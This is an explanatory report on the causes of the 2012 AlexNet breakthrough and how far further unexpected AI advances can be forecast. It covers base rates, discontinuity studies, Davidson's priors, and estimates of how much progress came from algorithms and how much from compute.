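# What could produce further unexpected AI breakthroughs after 2012, and how far forecasts of them can be trusted

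## What happened in 2012, and why did it surprise most researchers?

In deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program called a neural network learns a task from examples. Researchers had experimented with neural networks since the 1950s, but for most of that time other methods did as well or better. In autumn 2012 AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won an annual image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Deep learning then spread to speech, translation and games, and underlies today's chatbots.

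Few specialists expected AlexNet's result in 2012, although its main ingredients had been public for at least three years. Some people therefore argue that more surprises of the same kind should follow, because the things that made AlexNet possible are far more plentiful now. Judging that argument requires knowing roughly how AlexNet worked and where it came from.

### Networks, training and compute

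A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many small ones called neurons. A neuron takes in several numbers (x₁, x₂, …), multiplies each by a weight (w₁, w₂, …), and adds the products and a constant b to get a total, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. It then outputs a simple function of z. In AlexNet and many later networks, this function is max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise.

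Without that small kink at zero, the neurons would only multiply and add, and any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, as JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a review by a group of scientists for the US Defense Department, explains. With the kink, extra layers let the network separate things that no straight line could separate.

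In a network that classifies pictures, the first layer holds the brightness of each pixel and the last layer holds one number for each possible answer. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, whose last layer gives the probability of each of 1,000 labels for a picture. AlexNet is convolutional, meaning that its neurons apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner.

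The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Nobody sets them by hand; they start at random values and change during training. The network produces an output for an example, and a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the last layer to the first, calculating whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have brought the output closer to the right answer. Each parameter then moves slightly in the better direction. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, explains that after enough repetitions, a network trained on handwritten digits should give a high probability to "2" when shown a two, but not when shown another digit.

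Training needs many examples, because a network with millions of parameters can memorise a small set of pictures. It also needs compute, the computation used to train or run a system. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are roughly single additions or multiplications. AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion operations to process one image, and working out the corrections takes roughly another 2.8 billion. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, for a total of about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

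Two graphics chips (GPUs), which do many small calculations at once, finished this training in five to six days. Understanding AI puts the speedup over an ordinary processor at hundreds of times. Other groups that trained networks on GPUs around then measured speedups nearer 60 or 70 times, but even at 60 times, AlexNet's six days of training would have taken about a year on an ordinary processor. Krizhevsky spent a year repeatedly adjusting and retraining the network, and an ordinary processor would have given him time for roughly one attempt.

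### Three lines of work that nobody coordinated

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a famous early neural network, the Mark I Perceptron, which had one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few patterns a single layer could recognise, and nobody yet had a good way to train several layers. By the 1980s neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks, according to *Between the Booms*, a history published in Communications of the ACM.

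Geoffrey Hinton started work on neural networks in the 1970s, after they had gone out of fashion, and he stayed with them. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the papers that made backpropagation popular (others had found the basic idea earlier). Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto, then used it at Bell Labs to train convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to process cheques. The method failed on larger and more complicated pictures. Many researchers moved on to support vector machines, which draw the widest possible boundary between classes and have tidier mathematics. According to Understanding AI, a student who took Princeton's AI course in autumn 2008 could finish it thinking neural networks were a backwater.

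Nvidia made the chips, called GPUs, to draw three-dimensional scenes quickly in video games. In 2006 it announced CUDA, software that let programmers use them for other calculations. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had jobs such as weather simulation and oil exploration in mind, not neural networks specifically, and investors saw no large market in any of it. Nvidia's share price fell by 70% by the end of 2008, though the whole stock market fell sharply that year. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, during which Krizhevsky used it to train AlexNet.

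In 2007, Fei-Fei Li, a new professor at Princeton, set out to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that would cover every kind of object people commonly meet. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She first planned to hire undergraduates to do the labelling, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years. The finished collection held 14 million images in about 22,000 categories. ImageNet appeared in a poster session at the main computer vision conference of 2009.

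Li then turned part of ImageNet into a contest. The ImageNet challenge was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers can compare systems. Every team trained on the same images, about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every entry on the same unseen pictures. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. The contest drew eleven teams in its first year and fewer in its second. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it later drew teams from more than fifty institutions.

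The three lines came together in Toronto in 2011. Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data. He persuaded his fellow student Alex Krizhevsky, who was unusually good at making code run fast on GPUs, to try ImageNet. They used two gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each, in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house.

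### What the combination added

AlexNet was much like LeCun's networks of the 1990s. LeCun's 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. AlexNet differed mainly in size (Understanding AI calls it "simply far larger"), but it also used some newer techniques. The max(0, z) function made deep networks easier to train, as did dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training to discourage memorising. Still, nobody could have trained a network of that size in the 1990s, because researchers lacked both the chips and the pictures.

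Why believe that all three ingredients mattered? The contest itself offers decent evidence on the network. Support vector machines won in 2010 with an error of 28.2% and in 2011 with about 26%. In 2012 the runner-up had the same images as the Toronto team, used the older methods, and again finished at about 26%. So ImageNet without a neural network bought very little. (The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists AlexNet at 16.4%, probably the score of a version that learned only from the contest's own images. The 15.3% belongs to a blend of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection.)

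The evidence on the role of data is more mixed. In 2011 a group in Switzerland under Jürgen Schmidhuber had a convolutional network, DanNet, running on GPUs, and it won four image-recognition contests, so the method worked before it was applied to ImageNet. But those contests used smaller datasets, and the wins did not change the field, according to the historian Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, an account for the Computer History Museum in California. At least part of ImageNet's contribution was therefore a test hard enough that other researchers had to take notice. *Academic competitions* (2023), a survey of scientific contests, similarly describes the ImageNet challenge as a catalyst and test bed for the advances in neural networks rather than their cause.

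No single ingredient improved suddenly in 2012. GPUs had been getting faster every year, and ImageNet was three years old. JASON calls the growth of hardware and of labelled data "evolutionary developments" that together crossed a threshold. If that is right, someone who had tracked each input separately would have seen steady growth and no sign of a sudden advance.

### Who saw it coming

Computer vision researchers were the most surprised. Hsu writes that almost none of the field's leading papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. Li reacted to the winning score with disbelief, because she and most of her colleagues considered neural networks obsolete. In 2011, Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher who doubted neural networks, had told Hinton what sort of test would count. He first suggested an older contest, but Hinton objected that its dataset was too small,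 so Malik pointed him to ImageNet. Veterans of the field were still unconvinced when Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012, though LeCun stood up and called it a turning point.

LeCun, Hinton and Sutskever had expected something like this. But Hinton's expectation was not much of a forecast, because he had held the same belief in neural networks for decades, even through long stretches when the evidence was against it. Sutskever had a more specific expectation. He thought more data would improve performance, saw that ImageNet supplied the data, and acted on it within about a year of the first contest.

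Anyone who followed speech recognition had better warning of AlexNet. In 2009, three years earlier, Hinton's group used CUDA to train a neural network on Nvidia GPUs to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised even Hinton. He presented them at a conference that year and, by his own account, told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. DanNet's wins in 2011 were further evidence that neural networks trained on GPUs could do well at hard perceptual tasks, this time with images.

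Speech researchers also had an older reason to take data seriously. From the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM gave up on writing grammar rules and instead used a huge body of text to estimate which words were likely to follow which. Their largest source was 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's antitrust defence. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of five thousand words, and by about 1992 methods of this kind had displaced hand-written rules in language processing, as Communications of the ACM recounts. These methods were not neural networks, but their success showed that a simple program with plenty of examples can beat expert knowledge, a lesson many vision researchers resisted until 2012.

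Specialisation is one likely reason the news didn't travel. JASON remarks of AI research in general that an expert in computer vision may know rather little about language processing. The relevant evidence existed and a small number of people had put it together, so whether researchers were surprised in 2012 depended partly on what they had been reading.

### From one surprise to a forecast of more

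The argument that starts from this history has four steps:

1. The advance of 2012 was unexpected.
2. Certain inputs made it possible: a workable method, a large dataset, cheap compute, and people willing to try them together.
3. Those inputs have grown enormously since then, and AI itself has joined them as a tool of AI research.
4. More unexpected advances are therefore likely.

As early as January 2017, JASON described the successes of neural networks as "broad and unforeseen" and attributed them to GPUs and labelled data. It also cited a similar, older case, the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 mostly through very fast search, although people had long assumed that chess required something like human strategy. Tan and Lim (2018), in *The artificial intelligence renaissance*, likewise credited "a confluence of several factors" with solving problems that had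 looked too hard a few years before.

The Toronto team's experiments also suggested that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve the results. That prediction held up, and by 2015 the winning error rate had fallen to 3.57%, below the roughly 5% of a trained human. But it was a forecast of steady improvement, not of surprises. Accepting the first two steps doesn't commit anyone to dramatic conclusions. JASON accepted both and still saw no sign of a revolution in artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can perform any task a human can.

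The move from the third step to the fourth needs the most support. In 2012 hardly anyone was watching the combination of GPUs, neural networks and large datasets. Leading laboratories now plan around it, so further growth in compute and data could produce large advances that everyone expects, or smaller advances than expected if progress comes to depend on a scarce input that more chips and data can't replace. The argument works only if the growing inputs keep producing results well above what informed people predict.

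Four main factors might produce further unexpected breakthroughs. Commercial and military incentives could lead companies and governments to fund larger experiments and more work on unproven ideas; Google bought the AlexNet team's company within months of the contest. As the number of practitioners grows, more people might try a combination that everyone else has overlooked, as three people in Toronto did. Cheap cloud computing, which rents out processing power by the hour, could let people who own no suitable machines run serious experiments. And AI systems can now help with AI research, so each better system might help its makers find the next one sooner. Krizhevsky had no such help during the year he spent adjusting his network by hand.

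## What counts as an unexpected breakthrough, and how often does one occur?

In this report, a breakthrough is an advance that lifts a capability well above what the earlier trend implied, whether through a new idea or greater scale. A capability is something an AI system can do, usually measured by its score on a benchmark. "Unexpected" is harder to define, because people can be wrong about whether a method will work, how soon a capability will arrive, how large a step will be, or how fast the public will adopt a product.

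### Four ways to be surprised

The table sorts six well-known events by what seems to have surprised people most.

| Event | Main surprise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | The method worked | A neural network won the ImageNet contest when most vision researchers thought such networks obsolete. |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | The capability came early | Google DeepMind's program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, when many specialists thought this was about ten years away. |
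| The transformer, 2017 | The method worked | Google researchers built a translation network that dropped the usual word-by-word processing. Today's chatbots use descendants of it. |
| GPT-3, 2020 | The capability came early | OpenAI's language model could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | The public took it up fast | OpenAI put a chat window on a model much like those that developers could already rent. |
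| Reasoning models, 2024 | The jump was large | Models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored far above their predecessors in mathematics and programming. |

Several of these events could go in another row. Both AlexNet's method and its margin surprised people. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as its predecessor but was over a hundred times larger, so it could also count as a surprise that a method worked, with sheer size as the method. How far scale alone produces sudden capabilities is disputed. The transformer looked like a respectable improvement in translation in 2017, and most people saw its importance only later. ChatGPT isn't a breakthrough by the definition above, although it probably changed more minds about AI than the other five events did.

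These surprises need different kinds of evidence. To show that a capability came early, you need forecasts recorded beforehand. Whether a method was surprising depends on whom you ask. For example, speech researchers had better warning of AlexNet than vision researchers did. The size of a jump is easier to check, because anyone with the old scores can compare the new score with the earlier trend.

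### Measuring a jump in years

The most thorough attempt to do this across many technologies is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. It measures the size of a discontinuity, or jump in a trend, in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

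AI Impacts looked at 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from ship size to superconductors. It found 88 jumps that each equalled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 that equalled a century or more. Many of the jumps came in trends too irregular to predict the next point, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Of the 39 largest jumps, 14 were robust. Ten events produced all 14, since one event can move several trends.

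Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one robust jump equal to a century of progress. That figure is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as Sempere supposes, the share falls to 8%.

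The results also depend on the curve one expects a trend to follow. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and a curve fitted to that growth puts the Great Eastern only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Some of the ten jumps needn't have surprised anybody. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year from 1903, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they reached that range in 1919, the record reflected years of gradual improvement all at once, and the crossing speed rose about fourfold. Grace makes a similar point about ballistic missiles, which must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so someone watching rocket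 speeds could have predicted the jump of 1957. This resembles JASON's account of AlexNet, in which steadily growing inputs together crossed a threshold. Such a jump is predictable in principle, if anyone is tracking the right inputs and knows where the threshold lies.

Other jumps fit this account less well. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that temperature, and a year later a related one worked above 90 kelvin. Nuclear weapons came from newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Ten cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most.

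Only two of the 21 areas, chess and image recognition, concern AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. The best chess program's rating rose without such a jump from 1984 to 2018, although computers overtook the best human players in that period. Go is not on the list, even though AI Impacts had called it a particularly important case to check, according to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The proposed test would have adjusted Go ratings for hardware, which matters because a program can get stronger just by running on more chips.

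### AlexNet on the same scale

The winning error in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet brought it down to 16.4% in 2012, counting the version that learned only from the contest's own images. In percentage points:

- Progress from 2010 to 2011: 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points
- Progress from 2011 to 2012: 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points
- Years of earlier progress in the last step: 9.4 / 2.4 ≈ 3.9

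Percentage points are a poor unit here, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. A logarithmic scale counts proportional changes instead, so that every halving of the error is an equal step:

- Progress from 2010 to 2011: ln(28.2 / 25.8) ≈ 0.089
- Progress from 2011 to 2012: ln(25.8 / 16.4) ≈ 0.453
- Years of earlier progress in the last step: 0.453 / 0.089 ≈ 5.1

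AlexNet delivered four or five years of progress in one year. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three and four years, because it subtracts the year that passed. Using the reciprocal of the error rate gives six years. All of these are well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires before it counts a jump.

That seems to conflict with how people remember 2012. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* plots the scores of image-recognition systems and shows the first deep-learning entries far above the apparent ceiling of the older methods. But the two analyses use different baselines. AI Impacts extrapolates from the 2010–2011 trend, when the older methods were still improving. The runner-up's score in 2012 showed that they had since stopped improving. If the baseline is flat, any gain equals an infinite number of years of progress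 at the previous rate.

I would put little weight on either answer, because the trend before AlexNet has only two points. A straight line fits any two points, so we can't tell from them how much the winning score normally varied from year to year. AlexNet's step would have been worth 7.4 years if the 2011 winner had scored one percentage point worse, and 2.5 years if that winner had scored one point better. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous".

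AlexNet cut the winning error by 36% in 2012, compared with a 9% fall the year before. *Introduction to Computer Vision* lists a winning error of 2.25% for 2017, which means that the error fell by about a third a year on average over the five years after AlexNet. So 2012 looks more like the first year of a much faster trend than a single leap. The superconductor record changed in much the same way, from gains of about 0.4 degrees a year to nearly 6. A change of pace leads to larger forecasting errors than a single leap does, because the old trend line gets further from the truth every year.

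### From a count to a probability

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, used as a starting estimate for the future. AI as a field is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, 70 years ago. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant yearly rate, and there have been k of them in 70 years, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is

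P = 1 − e^(−10k/70).

With k = 1 this gives 13%, and with k = 5 it gives 51%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the count.

Quartz reported in October 2018 that the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, considered deep learning the only breakthrough in AI's history, with Go, chess and cancer diagnosis as "mere applications" of it. He also expected it to remain the biggest breakthrough for years. Chess fits his argument badly, since Deep Blue used no deep learning. Still, his way of counting is coherent. If only ideas that change the whole field count as breakthroughs, everything in the table above except AlexNet could be called a refinement or a use of deep learning.

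If a breakthrough is instead any advance that raises a capability well above its trend, the table contains about five, not counting ChatGPT. Even that count is generous, because nobody has measured all five against an earlier trend, and the measurement for AlexNet is shaky.

Even if we agreed on how many breakthroughs have occurred, the probability of another would be uncertain because so few events are compatible with very different underlying rates. If there was one breakthrough in 70 years, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of at least one more in the next ten years runs from under 1% to 55%, and if there were five, it runs from 21% to 81%.

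All five breakthroughs happened in the last 14 years, which also makes a constant rate look doubtful. If the period since AlexNet is the better guide, the four later events imply a 94% chance of another within ten years. Breakthroughs may have become more frequent, but people also remember recent advances better. A list drawn up in 1990 would have included some advances that hardly anyone mentions now.

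### Changing the clock

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for measuring how often breakthroughs occur, because AI research uses far more people and computing power in a year now than it did in 1960. If breakthroughs come from that work, a recent year should carry more weight. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a forecasting model that allows for this. The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), so its percentages don't apply to breakthroughs in general, but the method of weighting years by the work done in them still applies.

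Davidson starts from a rule the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events of unknown probability. Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that might produce AGI. The rule gives the first trial a one-half chance of success, and each failure lowers the chance for the next. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies a 91% chance that researchers would have succeeded within their first ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

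So Davidson replaces the one half with a much lower chance of success on the first trial. He looks at how long other scientific fields took to reach their goals, among other comparisons, and settles on about 1 in 300. In his preferred version, the chance on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (300 + n).

By 2020 the chance was 1 in 364 for the coming year, which adds up to about 4% over the 16 years to 2036. This total depends mostly on the chance assumed for the first year. Starting at 1 in 100 would give 9%, and starting at 1 in 1,000 would give 1.5%.

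Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. On the researcher clock, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He estimates that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research generally, so more trials fit into each year and his central estimate rises to 8%. On the compute clock, a trial is a 1% increase in the most compute ever used to develop a single system. This gives 15%, partly because he thinks a starting date later than 1956 makes more sense for this clock. His overall estimate, which combines the clocks, is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

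The table below applies the same clocks to the count of breakthroughs. It uses Davidson's growth figures, but the calculations are not his.

| What carries a constant chance | Another within ten years, if there has been one | Another within ten years, if there have been five |
|---|---|---|
| Each calendar year | 13% | 51% |
| Each researcher-year, with 11% yearly growth | 84% | over 99% |
| Each 1% rise in total researcher-years, with growth staying at 11% | 13% | 51% |
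| Each 1% rise in total researcher-years, with growth speeding up to 21% | 23% | 73% |
| Each 1% rise in the largest training run | 10% to 18% | 42% to 63% |

The 84% comes from exponential growth. If the number of researchers grew 11% a year, the next ten years would contain 1.8 times as many researcher-years as the whole history of AI. If every researcher-year had the same chance of producing a breakthrough, one breakthrough so far would imply nearly two more in a decade. But this assumes discoveries don't get harder as the easy ones are made. Davidson's 1% trials assume they do, in which case steady growth only keeps the rate of breakthroughs constant. The choice between these two assumptions changes the answer far more than the choice between counting researchers and counting compute.

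For the compute row, Davidson counted an increase of nearly 18 orders of magnitude from the compute one dollar bought in 1956 to the compute used to train GPT-3. He expected computing to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036, and the largest training run to cost between $100 million and $100 billion. The ranges in the table come from those two costs.

The bunching of breakthroughs after 2012 is also less surprising when time is measured by growth in compute instead of in years. GPT-3 used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. If AlexNet was close to the largest training run of its day, then about a third of all the growth in compute since 1956, counted in factors of ten, took place in the eight years between the two. This doesn't prove that compute caused the bunching.

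One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's model, objected that the model is useless because a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson concedes that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but argues that his results depend on the inputs he chose, not on the assumption of separate trials. I find that only partly reassuring, since he also calls his arguments for the most important input "fairly weak". Counting past breakthroughs avoids the guess about a first trial, but requires deciding what to count.

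### Can anyone predict a discovery?

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper gave an argument that seems to rule out forecasts of this sort altogether. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper criticized what he called historicism, which Mises Wire describes as any view that claims to predict the future course of human history. His best-known example was Marxism.

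*Can we predict the future course of history?* points out that the second step is the crucial one. Popper thought it convincing in itself, because knowledge that people will only gain tomorrow is by definition knowledge they lack today. Anyone who had predicted the transformer in 2012 in enough detail to build one would have invented it then. Likewise, fully describing the method behind the next breakthrough would mean inventing it rather than forecasting it.

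This is a good argument about the content of discoveries, but it doesn't rule out estimating how often they happen. Davidson, for example, cites an AI Impacts study of notable unsolved mathematical conjectures, which found that each had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. At that rate, mathematicians should solve about six out of every hundred such conjectures in the next ten years. We can make that estimate without knowing any of the proofs or which conjectures will be solved.

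People can sometimes predict what a discovery will achieve without knowing how it will work, as they did with the missile of 1957 and as the AlexNet team did when it forecast steady improvement. We have to check AI forecasters' record to learn how often they manage this, because logic alone can't tell us.

A weaker form of Popper's point still applies. An estimated rate is only useful if the conditions behind it stay roughly the same, and some discoveries change the rate of later ones. A rate taken from the past 70 years could be far too low if AI systems learn to do much of the work of AI research, or too high if the remaining ideas are much harder to find. To know in advance which will happen, a forecaster would need some of the knowledge that Popper said nobody can have yet.

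## How much of the progress since 2012 came from new ideas, and how much from scale?

Scale probably contributed more than ideas, though the two are hard to separate. For language models, the best-known estimate implies that larger training runs account for about three fifths of the gain up to 2023 and better methods for two fifths. Later experiments suggest that most of the gain from better methods came from two changes, both of which help much more in large training runs than in small ones. This makes breakthroughs harder to predict, because researchers can overlook an idea that looks ordinary in small experiments.

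### Why larger training runs give better predictions

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next.

A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the training run. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

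L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations.

Hoffmann's fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With 20 training tokens for every parameter, they give these results:

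| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 18.5% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, but by a predictable amount. A laboratory can therefore train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

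### Counting ideas in units of compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency since a chosen starting date.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP this year. Next year it uses five times as much compute, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for any given result. The new model's effective compute is

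10²⁵ × 5 × 3 = 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or 15 times as much as this year's. A second year at the same pace would make it 225 times as much. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give the fairest way to divide the credit. Compute gets ln 5 / ln 15, or 59%, and better methods get the other 41%.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. This combines growth of about 300,000 times in physical compute with a 25-fold gain from better methods. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for about 80% of the total growth. That share is rough because the 25-fold gain comes from image recognition, while the largest experiments included other kinds of AI.

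### How fast have methods improved?

Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. The best needed 44 times less than AlexNet, which would cut AlexNet's five or six days of training to about three hours on the same chips. The compute needed halved about every 16 months.

Even this fairly direct measurement depends on small choices. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If Krizhevsky had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. The method also measures only how little computation newer networks need to match an old result, so it leaves out anything they can do that AlexNet couldn't do with any amount of computation.

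Ho and colleagues used published results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 instead of retraining them. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which reduced it by a factor of roughly 22,000 over the whole period. The compute used grew by a factor of about ten million, which accounts for about 62% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

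Their formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. In practice the laboratories with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the formula can then attribute the effects of one to the other. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could shrink the estimated progress about tenfold. Ho and colleagues also left out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason at length.

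In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used benchmark scores to try to include more recent progress. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Their formula makes each score an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research institute Epoch AI, uses the same method with different units.

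They then estimated how much extra compute raises capability, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 units. The best models were also gaining 0.297 units a year beyond the gains from extra compute. To match one year of that progress through compute alone, a laboratory would need to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

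The central estimate is that methods become six times more efficient every year, with a range of 1 to 50 times. Most of this spread comes from differences between the three model families. The Llama 2 models imply a gain of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models, whose capability improved less with extra compute, imply 20 times. With only four models in each family, there is little basis for choosing between these estimates.

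### Which ideas mattered?

A factor of 22,000 is hard to trace to specific inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do so with two sets of experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard language model before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

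The first experiments were ablations, which remove or replace one component to see how much it contributed. The team replaced parts of a small modern transformer, such as the rule for adjusting parameters and the method for encoding word order, and measured how much more compute the altered network needed to reach the same loss. Most changes increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

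Together, the changes they tested made a transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so many of the improvements overlap. The team then added published estimates for three things they had not tested:

- "mixture of experts" networks, which use only part of the network for each token (2 times)
- better datasets (3 times)
- better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6 times)

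That brings the total to 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76. It is still 290 times too small.

In the second set of experiments, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. For a compute budget C, they fitted these curves to the avoidable part of the loss:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. In the experiments, this ratio rose from 7.9 at a fairly high loss to 29 at a lower one.

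The other change that matters more at larger scale is in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into parameters. For ten times as much compute, their formula called for 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose model was called Chinchilla, found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this example. Kaplan's advice did little harm at the sizes his team had tested, but it wastes more and more compute as runs get larger.

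Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both changes to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute that the long-run trend among notable models gives for 2023 (the top-performing models used more):

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance of data and parameters | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

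The total is about 3,360 times, much closer to 22,000. Better data, inventions the team didn't count, or errors in the fitted curves could explain the remaining factor of 6.5.

The LSTM experiments stopped below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures depend on extending a curve by another five orders of magnitude. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP, gave a total of more than 20,000. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

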